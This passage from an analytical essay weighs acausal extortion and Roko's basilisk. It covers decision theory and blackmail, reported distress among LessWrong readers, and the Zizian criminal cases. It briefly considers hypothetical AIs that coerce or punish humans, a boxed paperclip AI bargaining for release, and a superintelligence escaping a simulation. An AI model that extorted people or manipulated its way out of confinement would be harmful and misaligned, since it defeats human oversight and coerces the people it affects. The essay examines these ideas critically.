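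That last step is a large concession, because it means a person is exposed only if she has correctly worked out that punishing would be the AI's best policy. Two calculators agree on 6288 + 1048 because the answer depends only on those two numbers. Whether punishing is the best policy depends on how many people would give in, whether a bluff would work as well, and how other powerful agents would react. The short piece of reasoning includes none of these factors, so a person who follows it to the end still hasn't done the calculation the AI would do. Another commenter under Raemon's post noted that understanding a decision theory, even very thoroughly, is different from implementing it. Someone can explain TDT perfectly well and still make decisions the way people usually do.

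Another difficulty is that a frightened person wouldn't know what to do. When Horosphere asked LessWrong for strong arguments against acausal extortion, a few months before the post, one reply described two possible AIs that hate each other, each of which would torture people for having helped the other. Others added AIs that punish anyone who gives in to threats or wastes time worrying about them. These replies resemble a standard answer to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands money and promises an astronomical reward or threatens astronomical harm. The answer is that each such story has an opposite that is about as likely, so neither gives a reason to act.

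Horosphere denies that the possibilities are symmetrical, because a future AI is more likely to want to exist than not to. That is plausible, and even a modest asymmetry would leave some incentive. Suppose a punishment is worth −1,000 to the target, and there is a 0.6% chance of an AI that punishes people for not helping to build it and a 0.4% chance of one that punishes them for helping. Helping avoids an expected loss of 6 but adds one of 4, so the second possibility reduces the incentive to help by two-thirds, from 6 to 2.

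But even if a future AI would want to exist, a person still wouldn't know which AI to help, or how. Horosphere suggests that rival AIs could cooperate acausally and settle on one demand, but gives two candidates for it. In the post, the demand is faster AI progress. In a reply to a critic, Horosphere suggests instead that AIs everywhere might reward people for building one that is less peculiar to Earth, and notes that this might lose the AI valuable time. Someone who wanted to obey would have to choose between them. It is also unclear why anybody would build an AI that punishes people. One commenter pointed out that, in the popular version of the story, people have to agree to build such an AI before they can fear that others will build it without them. Horosphere's worry is about AIs in general, so it doesn't depend on anyone choosing to build that kind, but this makes it even harder to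 know what the AI would want.

### Refusing in advance

If a target would never give in, and the threatener knows this, the threatener can only lose by threatening her. Yudkowsky's advice to ignore acausal blackmail rests on this reasoning. UDT seems well suited to following that advice, because an agent using UDT can consider how its policy will affect the number of threats it receives. Still, nobody has proved that an agent using TDT or UDT would always refuse, or that it would give in.

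Horosphere worries that some people read about precommitment too late, after thinking hard about the threat. If the mechanism works as described, this shouldn't matter much. The AI responds to what a person would do, so someone who would refuse is a bad target whether she decided this before or after hearing of the threat. She doesn't have to be perfectly resolute either, since in the example the threatener still takes a loss if there is a 5% chance of her giving in.

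A more serious problem arises if the AI can't tell people apart. Suppose it knows only that 20% of those who have heard of the threat would give in. It then earns 12 per person by threatening all of them and punishing everyone who refuses. In the post, Horosphere doubts that anyone could escape by claiming to be different from the many people the idea disturbs. But the mechanism began with an AI that could work out how a particular person would reason. Such an AI would do better to leave the refusers alone and save the resources needed to punish them. An AI without that ability can't respond to anyone's private thoughts, so it is hard to see how thinking about the threat could expose a person to it.

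The AI might anticipate this and commit itself to punishing refusers as well, so that nobody gains by refusing. Whether refusal is still a good policy depends on how many threateners would do this. Suppose the target loses 20 units of utility if she gives in and 50 if she is punished. If every threatener leaves known refusers alone, she loses nothing by refusing. If a fraction f of them would threaten and punish her regardless, she loses 50f on average by refusing and 20 by giving in, so refusing is better as long as f is less than 40%. The argument for refusing therefore relies on logic and also on the assumption that most threateners care whether their threats succeed.

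Decision theorists on LessWrong call this sort of contest a commitment race, in which each side tries to bind itself first so that the other has to adjust. Yudkowsky thinks such races happen only between agents who will, in some sense, act like idiots when they meet somebody who appears committed. He illustrates his alternative with the ultimatum game, in which two people divide $10 and both get nothing if they don't agree. Suppose he thinks $5 each is fair and the other player demands $6. The demand succeeds if he always agrees, but if he always refuses, he loses $4 every time over a difference of $1. Instead, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player's expected return is then slightly below $6 × 5/6 = $5, so demanding $5 would have earned more.

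The same rule covers larger demands. He would agree to a demand for $8 slightly less than 5/8 of the time, so the other player would again average a little under $5. Committing to the demand earlier doesn't help the other player, because the demand never earns more than an even split would. Against somebody who insists on $6 anyway, he averages about $3.33 instead of the $4 he would get by always agreeing. He accepts this loss so that people who respond to incentives have no reason to make the demand.

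In the threat example, where the threatener would get nothing without the threat, the equivalent rule is to give in less than one time in eleven, which is less demanding than never giving in. But Yudkowsky's rule requires the player to have already decided that $5 is fair. If the other player sincerely believes that $6 is fair, each will think the other is demanding too much.

### Telling blackmail from bargaining

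LessWrong's users ran into this problem in the December 2010 thread on research careers. One of them proposed that a correct theory of Friendly AI shouldn't contain dangerous ideas, and that finding one would mean the theory was on the wrong track. Yudkowsky replied that this was "pretty much correct in this case", since Roko's post was wrong and a correctly programmed Friendly AI should not be a threat. Another user asked how he knew. Either he had worked out more decision theory than he had published, or he was refusing to call any theory correct if it had consequences he disliked. (The user then deleted the question, having guessed what Yudkowsky would say.)

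Vladimir Nesov, who also worked on these theories, thought the trouble lay in the word "blackmail". The rule that an agent should make trades but refuse blackmail requires a way to distinguish them, and he didn't know how to do this formally. He raised the problem in a separate post, *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* (Nesov 2010), and asked readers to leave powerful AIs out of it so that at least the abstract problem could be discussed during the ban. The post starts from a default, meaning what would happen if the other party did nothing. A blackmailer leaves you with two options that are both worse for you than the default, one of which is better for the blackmailer, while a trade gives you options that are better for you than the default.

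However, the default is no longer available by the time you have to decide. Suppose somebody has threatened to blow up your car unless you pay. The world in which they never approached you is now as impossible as any other world that didn't happen, so why should it affect your decision? If you look only at the payoffs that are still possible, the blackmailer is offering you an intact car in return for money, much as a car dealer does. Nesov suspected that "blackmail" might just be the feeling you get when your mind advises you not to cooperate, for reasons you can't inspect. If so, the rule "don't give in to blackmail" leaves the hardest part of the decision to intuition.

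Commenters tried several repairs. One proposed comparing the offer with what the other person would do if they thought you couldn't respond to incentives. If they would then rescue a drowning child for free, asking you for $1,000 to do it is blackmail. The same request from an AI that cares only about paperclips would be a trade, because the AI would otherwise let the child drown. The commenter noted that this test gives people an incentive to make themselves mildly sadistic, so that their threats look like offers. Another commenter under Nesov's post distinguished threats from offers by what you want the other party to do beforehand. You would want a threatener to pick somebody else, but a trader to pick you. A reputation for ignoring threats therefore helps an agent, while a reputation for ignoring offers hurts it.

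This last test seems the most promising, because it explains why precommitment is useful against one and harmful with the other. But it still needs an account of what would have happened if the agent had been known to respond differently, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that functional decision theory lacks one too. The test also doesn't settle some real cases. For example, a photographer takes pictures of a street, notices a couple having an affair in one of them, and offers to sell it to them. It is unclear whether this is blackmail, and whether the answer changes if he took the first picture by accident but now spends his afternoons near hotels hoping to take more.

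Lawyers draw a similar line using rules about what people are allowed to do. Berman (2010), in *Blackmail*, states the usual principle: a conditional threat to do something is ordinarily permissible if the act itself is permissible, which he calls bargaining, and ordinarily impermissible if the act is impermissible, which he calls extortion. On this view the car bomber is an extortionist because bombing cars is wrong. The principle has exceptions (it may be legal to reveal an affair but illegal to demand money for keeping quiet about it). More importantly for acausal threats, it works only among people who share a set of rules, and a human and an unknown future AI have no court and no agreed list of permissible acts.

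Another participant in the 2010 thread suspected that Nesov was assuming his conclusion. Perhaps, the participant suggested, Nesov couldn't find a satisfactory definition because he wanted one that made it rational to resist blackmail, and resisting might not be rational. Yudkowsky may have done the same with Friendly AI. His claim about it is close to true by definition, since he wouldn't call an AI friendly if it tortured people for failing to donate. The claim therefore doesn't cover other AIs, and one user replied at the time that a theory of how to build a friendly AI would contain plenty of dangerous ideas, because people could use it to build unfriendly ones.

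The claim about decision theory is stronger. Its supporters judge theories by how well agents who follow them do, and an agent known to give in will attract threats. By that standard, which doesn't mention blackmail or torture, a theory that told the agent to give in would be a bad one. But this shows only that a better policy would be desirable. An agent might meet so many stubborn threateners that giving in is the best it can do, as in the example with the fraction f. The correct theory would then have some unpleasant results, and nobody has proved that this can't happen.

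### Critch's argument that there is no serious hazard

Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems that bear on whether acausal trade is feasible, is more confident. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), he claims that the subject contains no powerful information hazards that "stand up to clear and circumspect reasoning". He objects to the usual picture, in which two civilisations simulate each other, so that each simulation contains another without end. He thinks that agents would reach agreements more efficiently by writing proofs about each other.

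He relies on a result called Payor's lemma. Let x stand for "both agents cooperate" and □x for "there is a proof that both agents cooperate". Each agent follows the rule that it will cooperate if it can prove □x → x, that is, if it can prove that a proof of mutual cooperation would lead to mutual cooperation. Together the two rules say that □(□x → x) → x. Mutual cooperation then follows in six lines:

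1. x → (□x → x), which is a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because a proof of x can be extended, using line 1, to a proof of □x → x.
3. □(□x → x) → x, from the agents' rules.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because lines 1 to 4 are a proof of □x → x.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The agents cooperate, and neither has had to simulate the other. Each does need to know that the other follows the rule.

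Taken alone, this makes acausal threats more plausible. Raemon reassures people that their brains aren't big enough to simulate a superintelligence, but brain size protects them less if a short proof can replace the simulation. One worried reader of Raemon's post, which also recommends Critch's essay, said the part about proofs had made the subject a bit more scary. But a proof needs premises. Critch's agents know each other's rules exactly, while nobody knows what rules a future superintelligence would follow.

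Critch argues that if distant agents can influence each other at all, there are probably a great many of them, so an agent would do better to ask what they would collectively value than to bargain with one at a time. They can also agree on norms and enforce them by refusing certain kinds of trade. He expects the most common norms to be about respecting boundaries, which means not interfering with a person, a home or a civilisation without consent. For example, civilisations might be expected to get our consent before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves or their ideas. This is reassuring because an agent that extorted strangers would be breaking such norms, and a large society of other agents would disapprove. The norms would also provide a shared idea of what is permissible, which Berman's principle lacks in the acausal case.

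This is a reason to doubt that a blackmailer would act alone and answer to nobody, but it doesn't establish Critch's opening claim. His mathematics concerns cooperation, and he says he is skipping the argument for why boundaries are so important. He also strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey the norms, so a blackmailer might be a system that hadn't.

A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* agreed that abstract reasoning would mostly replace simulation and that it is useful to think about the acausal economy as a whole, but doubted much of the rest. Searching for proofs is intractable in general, and nobody knows a natural way to extend the existing results much beyond simple programs playing the prisoner's dilemma. The norms might depend on facts about the wider universe that humans don't know, such as whether most civilisations hate logarithmic spirals. It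 is also unclear who counts as a member of the society. Humans might not be advanced enough, or they might already count as defectors because of how they treat animals, in which case others may treat them badly in return.

### "Roko's Basilisk may work on humans"

Horosphere takes up this question of membership in a post that replaces Roko's benevolent AI, which Horosphere thinks unlikely to exist, with any superintelligence whose goals depend on its existing. Such an AI might obey norms against extortion when dealing with minds fluent in acausal reasoning but still exclude humans, much as humans leave animals out of their own moral bargains. Horosphere reviews the usual objections and finds none conclusive. Horosphere also notes that LessWrong's users agree that the threat fails but not on why, and infers that the question is still open. The post concludes that a rational person who had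 already thought deeply about the basilisk would try to speed up AI progress.

Horosphere's post makes a valid objection to Critch's argument. If humans fall outside the society of acausal agents, its norms don't protect them, and Critch has no proof that they fall inside. But being outside would also make humans poor targets. Horosphere thinks they might be outside because they lack the fluency to take part in acausal interactions, and the threat needs a target who can take part in one. So the objection requires humans to be too unsophisticated for the norms to protect them but sophisticated enough to be blackmailed. Horosphere thinks this is possible because understanding a threat takes only simple reasoning, but recognising a norm against torture doesn't seem to take anything more complicated.

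The inference from disagreement is weaker, because people can reject an argument for different reasons when it has several faults. Each of the four steps depends on a different condition, and the AI has no motive if any step fails. If each step had, generously, a 10% chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole mechanism would have a one in ten thousand chance of holding, even though no single objection was conclusive.

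LessWrong's readers voted the post down to −8, which shows only that they disliked it. One critic complained that it was about arguments and not about reality, and distinguished whether anyone is actually being blackmailed from whether it would be rational for a non-human agent to change its behaviour in response to this kind of "acausal trade (trade and blackmail being indistinguishable in pure logic)". Horosphere answered that some humans are certainly trying to appease the basilisk, and that one could even call the post such an attempt. That is evidence that people can talk themselves into complying, but not that any AI would have a reason to punish those who don't, because the people who comply would behave the same way if the AI were bluffing or never existed.

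Another critic thought Horosphere was asking for a proof of impossibility, on the grounds that avoiding a bad enough torture outweighs everything else. The critic objected that a rational agent has to consider how likely an outcome is as well as how bad it would be. Horosphere replied that a very powerful counterargument would be enough, but that nobody had supplied one. The post sets a stricter standard. It asks readers to imagine giving the basilisk a probability of 0.1%, ignoring it, and turning out to be wrong, and it says that to someone being tortured, nothing would matter more than avoiding the torture.

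A person who reasoned like this would have to obey any threat that was frightening enough, however unlikely. Anyone could control her by describing a worse punishment than the last. By the logic of acausal blackmail, she would be the best possible target, so the post's conclusion recommends the disposition that would give a blackmailer a motive. Horosphere acknowledges the concern that reacting to the basilisk would validate its logic, but thinks that ignoring a real one would be worse for somebody who has already thought about it in depth. That is true only if the AI would punish her for refusing, which is the point in dispute.

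The same critic suggested writing out, at least in pseudocode, an agent that reasons itself into believing it can be blackmailed acausally, and then checking whether each of its inferences is rational. Whoever writes it would have to specify how the agent knows that the blackmailer exists, and why it should care about that blackmailer more than about all the others. Horosphere said they hadn't worked through particular possible worlds in detail because no single world would settle the matter, since what counts is how common each kind is. They also didn't want to become "more deeply entangled".

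## Has discussion of the subject harmed people?

The harm people have reported so far comes from fear, or from what frightened people went on to do. An argument can frighten people even if it is unsound. If acausal blackmail doesn't work on humans, nobody has become a target by reading Roko's post, but some readers may still have spent months believing they had. If the threat is real, an AI that doesn't exist yet would do the damage in the future, so there can't be any record of it now.

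The idea of the basilisk can distress people even if the threat isn't real, so reports of distress are no evidence for the threat, and refuting it doesn't show that the subject is harmless. When Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody had "actually been bitten" by the basilisk, he was talking about blackmail. That could be true even if the idea had made many people miserable.

### What people have reported

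The oldest report is Roko's account of the person at SIAI who had nightmares. It is second-hand, and Roko had a reason to mention it, since he was trying to show that CEV was dangerous. The *Observer* later repeated a rumour that LessWrong had removed the thread after a reader had a nervous breakdown. Wikipedia's article at one point claimed that Yudkowsky had said some readers had nervous breakdowns, but none of the three sources it cited supported this. Both claims seem to be exaggerations of Roko's remark about one person's nightmares.

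Accounts from the people affected are better evidence, but there are few of them. One came from the LessWrong user who took the idea seriously only after he learned that Yudkowsky had censored it. Another is a comment under *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, by someone who had been thinking about the subject for around ten months. The commenter had spent the previous few days reading pages about it, including that one, and felt stuck. The commenter was mainly anxious about having already thought about the subject in too much detail, which Yudkowsky had warned against in 2010.

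Raemon wrote the post because, about once a month, LessWrong's moderators got a new user who was worried about Roko's basilisk or some other form of acausal extortion. Raemon was estimating the frequency from memory, but was in a good position to know. These cases show that people were still getting frightened in 2023, long after the ban had ended.

Critch's evidence is more remote, since it reaches his readers third-hand. In *Acausal normalcy*, he says a few people told him that thinking about acausal trade had been a mental health hazard for people they knew. Two of his informants could have been describing the same person. Critch blames the effect mostly on poor framing, with too much attention to the worst possible trades. That is plausible, but he doesn't compare people who met the subject in a frightening form with people who met it in a calm one. His own essay is among the calmest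 writing on the subject, and it still made the worried commenter under Raemon's post more afraid.

Some evidence is also reassuring, such as Raemon's report of knowing roughly a hundred people who took acausal trade seriously and weren't worried about extortion. Some of them worked on AI alignment, and others had ordinary jobs and spent their free time hiking or making music. Gwern's remark that only a few members took the basilisk very seriously is reassuring too, but it was one user's impression, and it was about belief. Belief is a poor guide to distress, because people can be terrified of an idea they think is probably nonsense or accept it without worrying.

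### Why these figures give no rate of harm

One worried user a month is about twelve a year. Turning this into a rate of distress requires knowing how many people come across the idea each year and what share of those it distresses write to LessWrong. Nobody knows either number. Suppose 20,000 people a year learn about the basilisk in some detail, and one in ten of those it distresses writes in. Then 120 people a year are distressed, or 0.6%. If 200,000 people learn about it and half of those it distresses write in, the rate is 0.012%, fifty times lower. Both sets of assumptions are invented, and neither is clearly less plausible.

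Raemon's hundred untroubled people are little help in estimating how often the subject distresses people. Raemon was describing the people he knew who were calm, so the group would leave out any who were distressed. People who found the subject unbearable would also have had good reason to avoid LessWrong's moderators and their friends. Even if the hundred had been a random sample and none were distressed, the true rate could easily be as high as 3%, since at that rate a sample of a hundred would contain no cases about one time in twenty.

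It is also unclear how much of the distress the idea causes. Raemon suggests that some people are already prone to anxiety for unrelated reasons when they come across acausal extortion, and latch onto it to explain how they feel. Those people might otherwise have worried about an illness or a nuclear war, so the count may overstate how much distress keeping the basilisk from them would have prevented. But this worry has some features that make it unusually hard to get rid of.

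The evidence shows that some people have suffered, in at least one case for most of a year, and that new cases kept appearing. How often this happens is unclear from the evidence, which is consistent with one reader in fifty or one in ten thousand. Anyone who justifies a policy by the amount of distress it would prevent is therefore guessing, and so is anyone who dismisses the distress as negligible.

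### The "what if" loop

According to Raemon's post, a new user would typically describe their fears, commenters would explain why acausal extortion wasn't a danger, and the user would then ask about an edge case the explanation hadn't covered. Raemon found that no explanation really satisfied these users, because they could always wonder whether they had misunderstood it and were still vulnerable. He came to think that many of them were in an anxiety loop, in which worrying mostly led to more worrying. The commenter who had been worrying for ten months agreed that this was exactly what had happened to them.

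The state of the theory makes the loop worse. Nobody has proved that TDT or UDT agents would always refuse blackmail, so an honest expert can't give certainty to someone who demands it. The imagined punishment can be as bad as one likes, so even a tiny doubt seems to matter. Checking whether one is safe also feels risky, because thinking about the threat is supposed to create the danger, whereas checking a stove for a gas leak doesn't make a leak more likely.

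Raemon tries to break the loop by arguing that one should stop thinking about acausal trade whether or not it is risky. If it is, thinking about it is dangerous, and if it isn't, worrying about it is mostly a waste of time. This is a decent argument against further brooding, but it doesn't help somebody who fears that the damage is already done. It also skips a possibility Raemon himself lists, that extortion is likely and a person could take practical steps to prevent it. He rules this out by arguing that the threats don't work on humans, so an anxious reader who doubts that argument will still be anxious.

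Most of the post's advice is more practical. Raemon recommends enough sleep, decent food, time with friends and exercise, starting with a ten-minute walk for anyone who struggles to exercise. He suggests asking a friend to spend a couple of hours on the problem, preferably in person, with the stated aim of understanding it well enough to move on. He limits this to one or two conversations, partly because friends are wary of problems that never seem to improve. He also recommends a therapist, or self-help books based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). For persistent, intrusive worry, he suggests asking a psychiatrist about depression or anxiety, and would bet that these are relevant in more than 30% of cases lasting over a month. A commenter added that a therapist doesn't need to understand acausal trade to help with anxiety about it.

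Raemon called his suggestions first guesses and said he had never seen anyone go from really worried to not worried. He wondered whether people were voting the post down because it jumped to assuming that a worried person has an anxiety problem, instead of engaging with their argument. Another commenter pointed out that making "moving on" the goal is a way of not taking something seriously, and that a worried reader would probably be indignant at it. The commenter still thought it was often the right thing to do, because people who are curious about this subject soon need more theory than anyone has.

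Some frightening ideas do deserve attention. Raemon thinks it at least moderately likely that AI will kill everyone this century, and he advises people to absorb that information, grieve if necessary, and then decide what to do. He admits that the arguments for AI doom and for acausal extortion may look similarly bewildering to a newcomer. Another commenter agreed that extortion of humans by AIs probably doesn't work but worried about what might happen between AIs once they exist, which is a reasonable subject for research. Raemon didn't object to the research, but he compared an anxious person who wants to do it to someone who badly wants to text an ex at 2am. He said it might be a good idea some day, but probably only once they have stopped wanting it so much.

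### Does reassurance help?

Therapists who treat obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) would recognise the loop. In OCD, an unwanted thought causes distress, which the person tries to relieve by washing, checking a lock or asking for reassurance. On the usual cognitive-behavioural account, reassurance works like the other rituals. It brings relief for a while, which makes the person more likely to ask again when the doubt returns, and they never find out that the fear would have faded without it. In the standard psychological treatment, exposure and response prevention, patients face what they fear and resist the ritual. Therapists often ask relatives to stop answering repeated requests for reassurance.

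Fear of the basilisk particularly resembles scrupulosity, a form of OCD that centres on sin or morality. A person with scrupulosity may worry endlessly that a stray thought has damned them, and may confess the same thing to a priest many times without feeling forgiven. Psychologists use the term "thought-action fusion" for the belief that thinking about a bad event makes it more likely, or that the thought is as bad as the deed. In his post, Roko argued for a belief of this sort to readers who take arguments seriously, and Yudkowsky's reply in capital letters seemed to confirm it.

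The comparison is limited because nobody seems to have clinically assessed the people who write to LessWrong about the basilisk, and many of them may not have OCD or any other disorder. Trials of exposure and response prevention also test a whole course of treatment on diagnosed patients, so they don't show what happens when strangers on a forum decline to answer a question. Somebody who has misread the argument may feel much better after one clear explanation. Clinicians generally distinguish between giving a patient information they lack, which is a normal part of treatment, and repeatedly giving the same answer, which keeps the problem going.

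So the clinical picture supports something close to what Raemon did, which was to write down the main reasons once and then stop debating edge cases. It gives less support to his suggestion that people find another interesting subject to occupy their minds. If someone reaches for a distraction every time the fear comes up, this can become one more ritual for getting rid of it. Going for a walk while leaving the question unanswered is much closer to what a therapist would ask for. His idea of redirecting people towards Critch's question of what productive acausal societies would do is also less well supported. It might suit someone who is mainly curious, but it gives a person in the loop new edge cases to debate.

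Therapists also can't treat this fear by showing the patient that nothing bad happened. A person who is afraid of dirty door handles can touch one and notice that she stays healthy, but a punishment by a future superintelligence is always still to come. Therapists have the same problem with fears of damnation, and they usually aim to help the patient live with the uncertainty without trying to settle it, which doesn't require resolving the open questions in decision theory.

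### The Zizians

A much more serious claim is that ideas from this subject have contributed to deaths. The claim concerns a small group that outsiders call the Zizians, after Jack "Ziz" LaSota, its apparent leader according to the authorities. Since 2025, news organisations have linked the group to six deaths in three states, and some press reports have also connected it with an interest in decision theory.

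The table separates the deaths from the criminal charges over them.

| Event | Who died | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a landlord, California, 2022 | A member of the group, reportedly killed by the landlord | Two members face charges of attempted murder and murder |
| Shooting at a home in Pennsylvania, December 2022 | The parents of Michelle Zajko, a member | Zajko faces two counts of first-degree murder |
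| Killing of the same landlord, California, January 2025 | The landlord | Another member faces a murder charge |
| Traffic stop, Vermont, 20 January 2025 | A Border Patrol agent, and a member shot by agents | Teresa Youngblut, a member, faces a murder charge and possibly the death penalty |

Two of the six dead belonged to the group, and no other member killed them, so "linked to six deaths" doesn't mean that members are accused of shooting six people. None of the defendants had gone to trial when the Associated Press reviewed the cases in early 2026 (*A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, The Independent). Prosecutors charged Zajko with the murders that June (Keays, 2026, *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*). Youngblut's case had its first hearing in more than a year on 28 September (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it,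 I’ll do it’*).

The defendants contest much of the official account. WBUR's *Zizians group member pleads not guilty to murder and other charges* (2025) reports Youngblut's plea. Her lawyers say that the agents already knew her companion's visa was valid and decided, more than half an hour into the stop, to remove the pair from their car by force on suspicion of "alien smuggling". NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026) contrasts this with the earlier official account that agents made the stop because a database wrongly listed the visa as expired. Court records allege that Youngblut then fired without warning. If the defence is right about the stop, the immediate cause of the shooting can be explained without decision theory, although this wouldn't settle who was to blame.

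In a 20-page handwritten letter that her lawyer gave to the Associated Press, Zajko denied killing her parents, WHYY reported. In a later court filing she suggested that her father might have killed her mother and then himself. She blamed the Vermont shooting on a border force that she said expects to get away with killing people, and claimed that the authorities had arrested the group to stop them from clearing Youngblut. LaSota's lawyers reject both the name "Zizian" and the word "cult", according to HeadTopics' *Zizians Cult Linked to Six Deaths Explored in Andy Ngo's Book*, a news aggregator's summary of a book by a conservative activist. Neither Zajko nor LaSota's lawyers attributed anything to TDT or acausal threats in these statements, but they would be unlikely to, since a defendant who denies a killing has no reason to explain what inspired it.

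Journalists disagree about what held the group together. The Associated Press describes radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and artificial intelligence, and its review of the cases doesn't mention decision theory. CBS News says members connected online over shared anarchist beliefs. KYW Newsradio's *Delaware County woman faces trial this week for crimes* adds sleep deprivation, an apocalyptic fear of AI, and the idea that each half of the brain has its own gender. With so many unusual beliefs in one small group, it would be hard to isolate the effect of any one belief even if the facts of each death were settled. Some of these factors, especially sleep deprivation, could affect people's judgement whatever they believed about distant agents.

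If decision theory did play a part, it was most likely through the rule that an agent should never give in to threats. Someone might take this as a reason to escalate every ordinary quarrel, thinking that people who expect her to escalate will leave her alone. This misreads the rule, because refusing a demand is different from attacking whoever made it. Refusal also deters only people who can predict it, and a stranger who has never heard of her policy can't. But people do misapply theories, and waitingforgodel's 2010 protest is a mild example. He explained his reasoning at length in public, so there is little doubt that his idea of precommitment motivated the protest, though probably nobody was harmed.

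There is no comparable evidence for the Zizians. People built reputations for never backing down long before anyone wrote about TDT, so violence that looks like a refusal to yield doesn't point to LessWrong as its source. Showing that the theory mattered would require testimony or writings that tie it to a particular decision to use force, and some reason to think the person would have acted differently without it. The trials may produce such evidence. For now, the case supports at most the suspicion that a group already in serious trouble found these ideas useful.

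## Is the subject worth most people's time?

Reading about acausal trade could be a poor use of people's time even if it harms almost nobody. In his 2010 comment on Roko's post, Yudkowsky gave a reason to ignore the subject that has nothing to do with blackmail. He said that people should leave any acausal trade worth doing to a Friendly AI.

There are reasons to wait besides avoiding a hard job. Delay can lose an ordinary trade, but an acausal trading partner responds to a prediction of what humanity will eventually do, and may not care whether humanity does it this century or in ten thousand years. If so, humanity would lose very little by waiting, and a superintelligence is much less likely than a person to make a bad deal.

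Yudkowsky's advice is about making acausal trades, though, and doesn't settle who should study them. Somebody has to build the Friendly AI first, and it will need a decision theory that handles these trades well, or at least the ability to work one out. Yudkowsky was working on that problem when he gave the advice. His advice is a good reason for most people to leave acausal trade alone, but a much weaker one for a decision theorist.

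### What humans can't yet do

The main obstacle to acausal trade now is that nobody knows enough about the other side. One LessWrong user tried to make such trade sound ordinary with a story about a student of history who learns that an ancient civilisation badly wanted apples in certain places and would donate to charity in return. She puts an apple in the right spot, hoping that the civilisation's descendants will keep to the bargain. A critic answered that a real acausal trader would have no historical records. She could only deduce that such a civilisation might exist somewhere, along with others that hate apples in that spot and would respond by funding a Puppy-Kicking Foundation, and she couldn't tell which kind is more common.

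Better guesses wouldn't be enough either. Suppose someone has locked up an AI that cares only about paperclips, and it offers her half the universe if she lets it out. She reads its code, doesn't really understand it, and guesses there is a 50% chance that it will keep its word, so letting it out seems to be worth a quarter of the universe. But the AI can later see that she would have guessed the same if it had planned to keep everything, so it gains nothing by giving her half. The trade works only if her decision depends on what the AI will really do.

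Nobody could find out afterwards whether a trade had worked, either. In *Beyond astronomical waste*, Dai (2018) considers the possibility that a superintelligence descended from us could affect universes with far more resources than ours, perhaps by escaping a simulation run in one of them. He notes that this raises philosophical questions "for which no empirical feedback seems possible", and that it would be very easy to make a mistake in the reasoning. For instance, a civilisation might miscalculate a plan's value, or not know how to value beings unlike any it has met.

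Researchers can check some of their ideas by proving theorems about simple programs that read each other's code, or by looking for made-up cases in which a decision theory gives terrible advice. Studies have also looked at whether this kind of cooperation works among people on Earth, and a commenter under *Acausal normalcy* described the results as mixed. None of these checks would show whether a distant civilisation had kept its side of a bargain.

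It isn't clear that acausal trade happens at all. In *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade*, Tom Davidson suggests that our world is just what a distant trader would want to simulate, because it would show who ends up with power after advanced AI and what they want. A commenter replied that every known decision theory has serious flaws, so nobody can yet confidently derive acausal trade from one. Davidson thought this standard was too strict, since people can know that murder is wrong without having solved ethics. He thought that several decision theories imply such trade makes sense, and that only some powerful agents need to follow one of them for it to happen.

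The sceptic also raised a free-rider problem. There are too many civilisations for any one to simulate them all, so each would simulate a sample and treat the rest according to the averages. A civilisation outside the sample could enjoy the benefits without contributing. Davidson answered that if every civilisation simulates a million others, on average a million others are simulating it, and those civilisations could reward only the ones they see rewarding others. He conceded that civilisations might not reach this arrangement.

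If some members drop out, the trade could shrink by more than what they contributed, because those who remain have fewer partners to gain from and may contribute less. Suppose each member contributes one unit for each partner. Ten members then contribute 10 × 9 = 90 units and five contribute 5 × 4 = 20, so losing half the members removes more than three-quarters of the trade.

A commenter under *Worrying less about acausal extortion* argued that many questions would matter a great deal if anyone could do something about them, but are unimportant in practice "because we do not have an attack". Physicists mostly ignore antigravity for the same reason, although it would be extremely useful.

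This is a good argument against spending years on how to bargain with particular aliens. It is less convincing as an argument against studying the underlying theory, where people have made some progress. Davidson's sceptic mentioned that for the first half-century of decision theory, nobody thought updatelessness (the central idea of UDT) might be worth investigating. The sceptic meant this as a warning against overconfidence, but it also suggests that a field can go decades without a way to make progress on a problem because nobody has looked for one.

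### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

The most developed argument that the subject matters now is called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Caspar Oesterheld set it out in 2017, originally under the name of multiverse-wide superrationality. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The universe is very large, perhaps infinite, so it contains a great many agents who are deciding how far to pursue their own values and how far to help others.
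2. Some of them reason enough like you that your decision is evidence about theirs, as in a prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy.
3. Many of these agents have different values from yours, and some of them care about what happens in places they can't reach, including here.
4. If you give some weight to their values, you should expect more of them to give some weight to yours.
5. So where you can help their values a lot at little cost to your own, you should.

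Someone following ECL reasons that if she does something, others like her are probably doing it too. She needs a rough idea of what those others value, but she isn't making a deal as a trader would, so she doesn't have to predict what one distant partner will do. The objection that humans can't model their partners is therefore weaker against ECL than against trade.

The size of the universe affects which sacrifices are worthwhile. Suppose cooperating sets your values back 1 unit and benefits someone else's by 5, and that your cooperating makes each similar agent 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate. With a single counterpart, you would give up 1 unit for an expected gain of 0.05. With a million agents who share your values and a million who have different ones, you should expect about 10,000 more in each group to cooperate if you do. Those who share your values give up 10,000 units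 in total and the others contribute 50,000, so your values gain about 40,000, even after subtracting the 1 unit you gave up yourself.

The same example shows how the argument could fail. It assumes that agents with different values are as strongly correlated with you as agents who share yours. If your cooperating made them only 0.1 points more likely to cooperate, they would bring in 5,000 units, less than the 10,000 given up by cooperating, and you would do better to pursue your own values. With these payoffs, cooperating is better only if your correlation with them is more than a fifth as strong as your correlation with agents who share your values, and nobody knows how to measure either correlation.

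Oesterheld's practical recommendations are fairly ordinary. He thinks ECL favours cooperation between people, moral pluralism, moral reflection, and making sure that our descendants, who will be better at ECL, take part in it. More recent advocates concentrate on getting powerful AI systems to engage in ECL, whether or not those systems share human values. We could only satisfy distant agents' preferences about our part of the universe. For example, we could make more green triangles here if they wanted that, but we couldn't send them ice cream to eat.

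### Objections to ECL

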